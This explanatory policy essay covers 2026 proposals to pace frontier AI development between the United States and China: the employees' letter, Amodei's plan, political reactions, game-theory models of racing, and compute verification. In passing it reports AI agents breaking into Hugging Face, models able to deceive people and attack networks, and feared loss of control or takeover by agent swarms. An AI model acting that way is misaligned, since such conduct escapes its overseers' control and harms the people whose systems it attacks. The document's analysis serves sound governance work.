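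Washington can limit what it gives up to hold talks by deciding in advance that chip licences are not on the AI agenda, and that it will neither delay a control for the sake of a meeting nor offer Beijing concessions to attend one. This policy would be easier to maintain if the incident channel moved out of the trade talks to a permanent office with its own technical staff. The two governments could also test that channel, for example by having Washington send Beijing a practice notice and time the reply.

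## The 2026 call to slow frontier AI

Officials can use an incident channel only after something has gone wrong. In the summer and autumn of 2026, many people who build frontier models asked for a way to slow development so that safety research could catch up before a worse accident. A slowdown in both the United States and China would be the most demanding form of cooperation.

### The employees' letter

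On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), they included Amodei and worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies. Five days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist.

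The signatories wanted Washington to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools would be for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so someone could sign it without believing that one was needed yet. The letter argued that the work was urgent because leading companies thought they might soon automate AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

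Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a dilemma in which a company that slows down alone risks losing customers and researchers to its competitors. OpenAI had just admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development."

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic had already concluded that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each verifying that the others had stopped. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai took this to mean that both the United States and China would have to take part.

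### Amodei's plan

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was beginning to help build its own successors. The Hugging Face attack also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could seize control of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is his own untested judgement.

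Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. Today's models can deceive people and attack networks, so researchers can now study these behaviors directly. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. His argument answers the objection that safety research depends on having capable models, but only if models at today's level behave enough like the later ones that worry him.

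His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. They would need the government's help, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law.
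- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Amodei's model for this limit is the SALT agreements.

He also wants to make it harder for China to catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his measures: limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, so a longer lead would let them spend more time on safety. In May, Anthropic had argued that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task was to avoid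 squandering their advantage.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei again called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined an American law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

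Some critics distrust Anthropic's role in the call. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserved every company's position would therefore suit Anthropic. This is a good reason for legislators, rather than the companies, to set the limits, but it doesn't show that limits are unnecessary. Mowshowitz, by contrast, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's standards are still far too low to justify its own race to superintelligence.

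In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) attacks the part of the plan about China. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities it must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks why Amodei assumes that Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant. Amodei has himself warned about loss of control, so he can't easily dismiss that question.

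### How Trump, Beijing and other developers replied

Trump rejected the idea within days. He repeated that whoever wins AI wins and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, The New Indian Express reports. He called the campaign a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had argued for speed by pointing to the American lead, which he estimated at six to nine months. "So really, every month counts," he said, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

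In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" or anything else that would "control and stifle" AI. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, also reports that he called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed to be managed carefully. The next day he announced the undefined joint guardrails with Xi, and that month he said he didn't mind guardrails at home. He could accept rules against particular misuses without contradicting himself, but a cap on the speed of development is close to what he said he would never allow.

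Chinese state media treated Amodei's essay as a plan to hold China back. A Global Times passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes it as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper does not speak for the government on every point, but the complaint is easy to understand, since Amodei wants China to accept a slowdown and go without the best chips. Over the summer, Xi had called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control, all of which a country could adopt without slowing its AI development.

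Other American developers were more supportive. Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to let embedded evaluators into OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Companies also continued to invest heavily in stronger models. They could endorse the principle without giving up much while Trump's opposition made a binding limit unlikely.

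### When slowing down serves both sides

A simple game shows why people who want the best for their own country can disagree about a slowdown. Suppose that the United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 5, as if they had tossed a coin for the 10. Any racing also adds a probability *p* of a disaster, such as loss of control, that costs each side 50. The average cost of that risk is 50*p*, so one side's results are:

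| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 0 − 50*p* |
| Race | 10 − 50*p* | 5 − 50*p* |

If *p* is zero, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 10 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 5 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 5, although both would prefer the 6 from mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a 2025 RAND report also treats the race to AGI as one.

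If *p* is above 8 percent, racing alone is worth less than 6, so a side that expects its rival to hold back should do the same. At 10 percent, for example, racing alone is worth 5. But a side that expects its rival to race should still race, because racing gets it 0 and holding back gets it −5. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which the outcome depends on whether each side trusts the other to hold back.

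How much each side must trust the other depends on *p*. Let *q* be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 6*q* − 50*p*(1 − *q*) on average, and racing is worth 10*q* + 5(1 − *q*) − 50*p*. Holding back is better if *q* is greater than 5 ÷ (1 + 50*p*). Each side therefore has to be 83 percent sure that the other will hold back if *p* is 10 percent, but only 45 percent sure if *p* is 20 percent.

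Disagreement about *p* explains much of the dispute. Someone who considers an AI takeover a hoax, as Trump has said he does, puts *p* near zero and has no reason to hold back. Someone who puts it at 5 percent should want a mutual slowdown, because mutual racing is worth only 2.5. But racing alone is still worth 7.5, so that person would be tempted to cheat and needs an agreement with penalties. Above 8 percent, good information about the rival may be enough without penalties.

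People also disagree about how much racing alone is worth. If it were worth 30 instead of 10, *p* would have to exceed 48 percent for restraint to make sense, and at 60 no probability of disaster would be high enough. The New Indian Express quotes Bessent saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Someone who believes that can take the danger of AI very seriously and still want to race.

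Amodei seems to fear both disaster and Chinese dominance. If *p* is 20 percent and holding back while China raced would be worth −20 to the United States instead of 0, before counting the risk of disaster, Washington would have to be 81 percent sure that China would also hold back, instead of 45 percent. This helps explain why he wants a slowdown but insists on verification and on keeping the American lead.

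The example assumes that one country racing is as dangerous as two. If instead a single racer creates a 10 percent chance of disaster and two create 25 percent, a country whose rival is already racing gets −7.5 by joining and −5 by staying out, so it should hold back. Those who want their country to slow down alone need to believe something like this, or that their country's restraint would change the rival's behaviour.

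All the figures in the example are invented, and the two governments may disagree about them. Researchers from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, have modelled a case in which the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei's plan assumes this. In the model, greater fear of a catastrophe stops the laggard from sprinting, but having fewer chips does not. Sharing evidence from incidents such as the Hugging Face attack might therefore do more to bring about a slowdown than another export rule. Chip controls can still limit how far the laggard gets, which matters if Beijing remains unconvinced of the danger.

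### How much safety a leader can afford

Countries that race can also choose how careful to be. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can give up safety for speed. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0, which makes disaster certain, and 1, which rules it out. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. *Enmity* measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 would be as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 would find a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

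Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader is too careful, the other team can win by taking more risk, and whether it wants to depends on its enmity. In this model, the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by enmity. With an enmity of 0.4, the safety level is 0.5, which leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.8, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent.

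Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams can become more reckless when they know more about one another's capabilities. A team that learns it is only slightly behind knows it could win the race by taking a small extra risk. Washington and Beijing might therefore be safer if they showed each other that they were keeping to their limits without revealing exactly how good their best models were. This would be hard if the agreement limited capabilities rather than chips.

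### Why a close race favours a truce

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the United States has more reason to stop racing when China catches up. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start should probably run, but if both runners start together, each should prefer to cancel the race.

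The earlier game gives a similar result. If the American lead gives the United States an 80 percent chance of winning when both countries race, racing is worth 8 to the United States and 2 to China, before counting the risk of disaster. China then prefers a truce whatever the value of *p*, but the United States prefers one only if *p* is above 4 percent. A lead of six to nine months thus makes it easier for the United States to slow down without falling behind, but also makes a slowdown less attractive to it.

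Supporters of racing can reply that AI has what economists call momentum, meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the last. Goldstein and Salib accept that this would justify pushing on for a country with a long lead, but argue that extra effort gains the least when the two sides are level, because the first steps are worth little and the rival can match them. Their advice is strongest if Chinese developers draw level again, and was weaker in late 2026, when the American lead seemed to be growing.

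Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, go further and deny that the contest is a race. One person's use of an AI model doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so they compare AI to a stag hunt, in which hunters catch more together than alone. They have a good case for medical research, trade, and preventing mistakes that could lead to war. But military power is relative. Even if two armies can run copies of the same model, each would rather have a better one than its enemy. Being able to share models makes a stag hunt possible, but whether the countries are in one depends on how much they could gain by winning a race and how dangerous racing would be.

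### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib proposed their own alternative in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025). They reject disarmament because AI, unlike a missile, could cure diseases and make countries richer. A finished model can also be copied at almost no cost, so the leading country could end the race at once by sharing its best model. But neither country could be sure the other was sharing its best model.

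They therefore propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, perhaps OpenAI with DeepSeek, under the name OpenSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into it, which should make it the best laboratory in the world. It would train one base model and produce a version for each country. The countries would also split the compute for running the models roughly equally, since a country can do little with a model if it lacks the chips to run it. With no rival close behind, the laboratory could spend more time on safety.

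The plan would remove much of the reason for racing, but the United States would have to give China roughly equal access to its best AI and to the compute for running it. That would mean abandoning the chip controls before knowing whether the partnership worked. American engineers would share secrets with colleagues whom Beijing could call home at any time. Each government would also have to check that the other wasn't secretly running a better laboratory, so the plan would need much of the same verification as a slowdown. The two governments can't yet agree on what to call their dialogue, so they are unlikely to merge their best laboratories soon.

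By October 2026, Goldstein and Salib (2026) had made a more pragmatic proposal in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to obtain a mutual slowdown. In the earlier game, if a deal that froze China's position were worth only 3 to Beijing, China would prefer it to racing alone only if *p* exceeded 14 percent, rather than 8 percent. Amodei wants to maintain export controls, which gives Beijing less to gain from signing. Under the kind of deal Goldstein and Salib suggest, China would get relief from the pressure if it kept its side.

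### Whether China would catch up if America slowed alone

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down somewhat without any agreement, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American ones. They train on the answers of American models, copy methods that others have tested, and buy training data months later at a fraction of the price. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader and loses some of that help if the leader slows.

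Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which the Institute for Progress thinks should put them about 13 months ahead. The actual gap is six to seven months, and the institute attributes most of the difference to distillation. Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. On that basis, American companies that gave up half their training compute would lose about three months of their lead.

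American companies could also build models at the usual speed but release them later. If they held each model back for six months, Chinese developers would wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk expects such delays to preserve or even extend the American lead. But delaying releases would do nothing about dangerous agents inside the companies, where the Hugging Face attack began.

These estimates depend on a historical link between compute and capability that may not last, and on scarce evidence about distillation. Anthropic reports early signs that its new protections have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around the protections. If such protections succeed, the American lead should grow, but Chinese progress will depend less on American progress. An American slowdown would then no longer slow China much, and each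 month of slowdown would shrink the lead by nearly a month.

ChinaTalk's argument therefore supports a slowdown of a few months better than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The longer slowdown would use up most or all of a seven-month lead unless China also slowed.

### What inspectors could verify

The less dangerous racing is, the better verification has to be. If *p* is 20 percent in the earlier game, inspectors only need to make each side slightly less than 50 percent confident that the other is complying. If *p* is 10 percent, they need to make each side 83 percent confident. Officials who doubt the danger will therefore demand the most intrusive inspections.

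Inspectors could begin with chips. A few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, so inspectors could compare factory records with each country's declarations and then count the chips in data centres. Counting China's existing stock would be much harder. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips differ by more than a million, and a false declaration within that range could go undetected. Inspectors would also have to monitor Huawei's suppliers, as Americans once monitored the missile factory at Votkinsk.

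Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Including servers and cooling, an H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the two countries limit how many gigawatts of new data centres anyone may build. The blog post describes this limit as coarse, but satellites and power companies' records would reveal most violations. However, newer chips do more work per watt, so the limit would slow the growth of compute without stopping it. A site with 10,000 chips, which needs only 14 megawatts, could also pass for an ordinary factory.

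Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has helped to design a fuller agreement. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes how each country would regulate its own companies while the other countries checked that it did. Kokotajlo and his co-designers estimate that about 99 percent of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add at most about 1 percent to the price of a new data centre. They argue that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with projects run in the open.

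The remaining 1 percent is enough to train a strong model. The Institute for Progress estimates that American companies will produce well over 13 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and 1 percent of that is more than 130,000. A secret project of that size would fall behind companies that kept advancing, but it might overtake companies that had stopped. Kokotajlo's argument therefore supports a slowdown better than it supports a complete halt.

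Counting chips would not reveal what they were being used for. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering questions about recipes. It also notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries could not reliably detect from a distance. Inspectors inside a data centre could learn more. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so devices on the network could help detect a big training run. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors could then compare snapshots from a sample of chips with the developer's records.

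The speed limit that Amodei wants would be harder to enforce. AI systems doing research mostly write code and run experiments, which uses a company's chips in much the same way as customers' programming does. Amodei concedes that developers may find ways around limits on inputs. Embedded evaluators could read internal messages and ask engineers what the systems were for, but American evaluators would mainly reassure Americans. To reassure Beijing, American companies would have to admit inspectors from China, or perhaps from a third country that both governments trusted, and Chinese companies would have to accept similar inspections.

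Better methods could make a cap on chips ineffective even if the chips were counted accurately. Suppose researchers cut the compute needed for a given model by two-thirds every year. After two years they would need a ninth as much, so a hidden site with 10,000 chips could do what had taken 90,000 when the agreement began. Negotiators could lower the cap each year, but they would have to guess how fast secret research was moving. They could instead limit models' capabilities, but the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

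Kokotajlo's plan would reduce what a country could gain by breaking the agreement. If the agreement collapsed, the two countries would destroy the compute they had added since signing it. Each might hold a switch that could disable the other's new chips. Or they might build new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. But each government would have to give its rival the power to disable machines worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a false alarm could wreck both the machines and the agreement.
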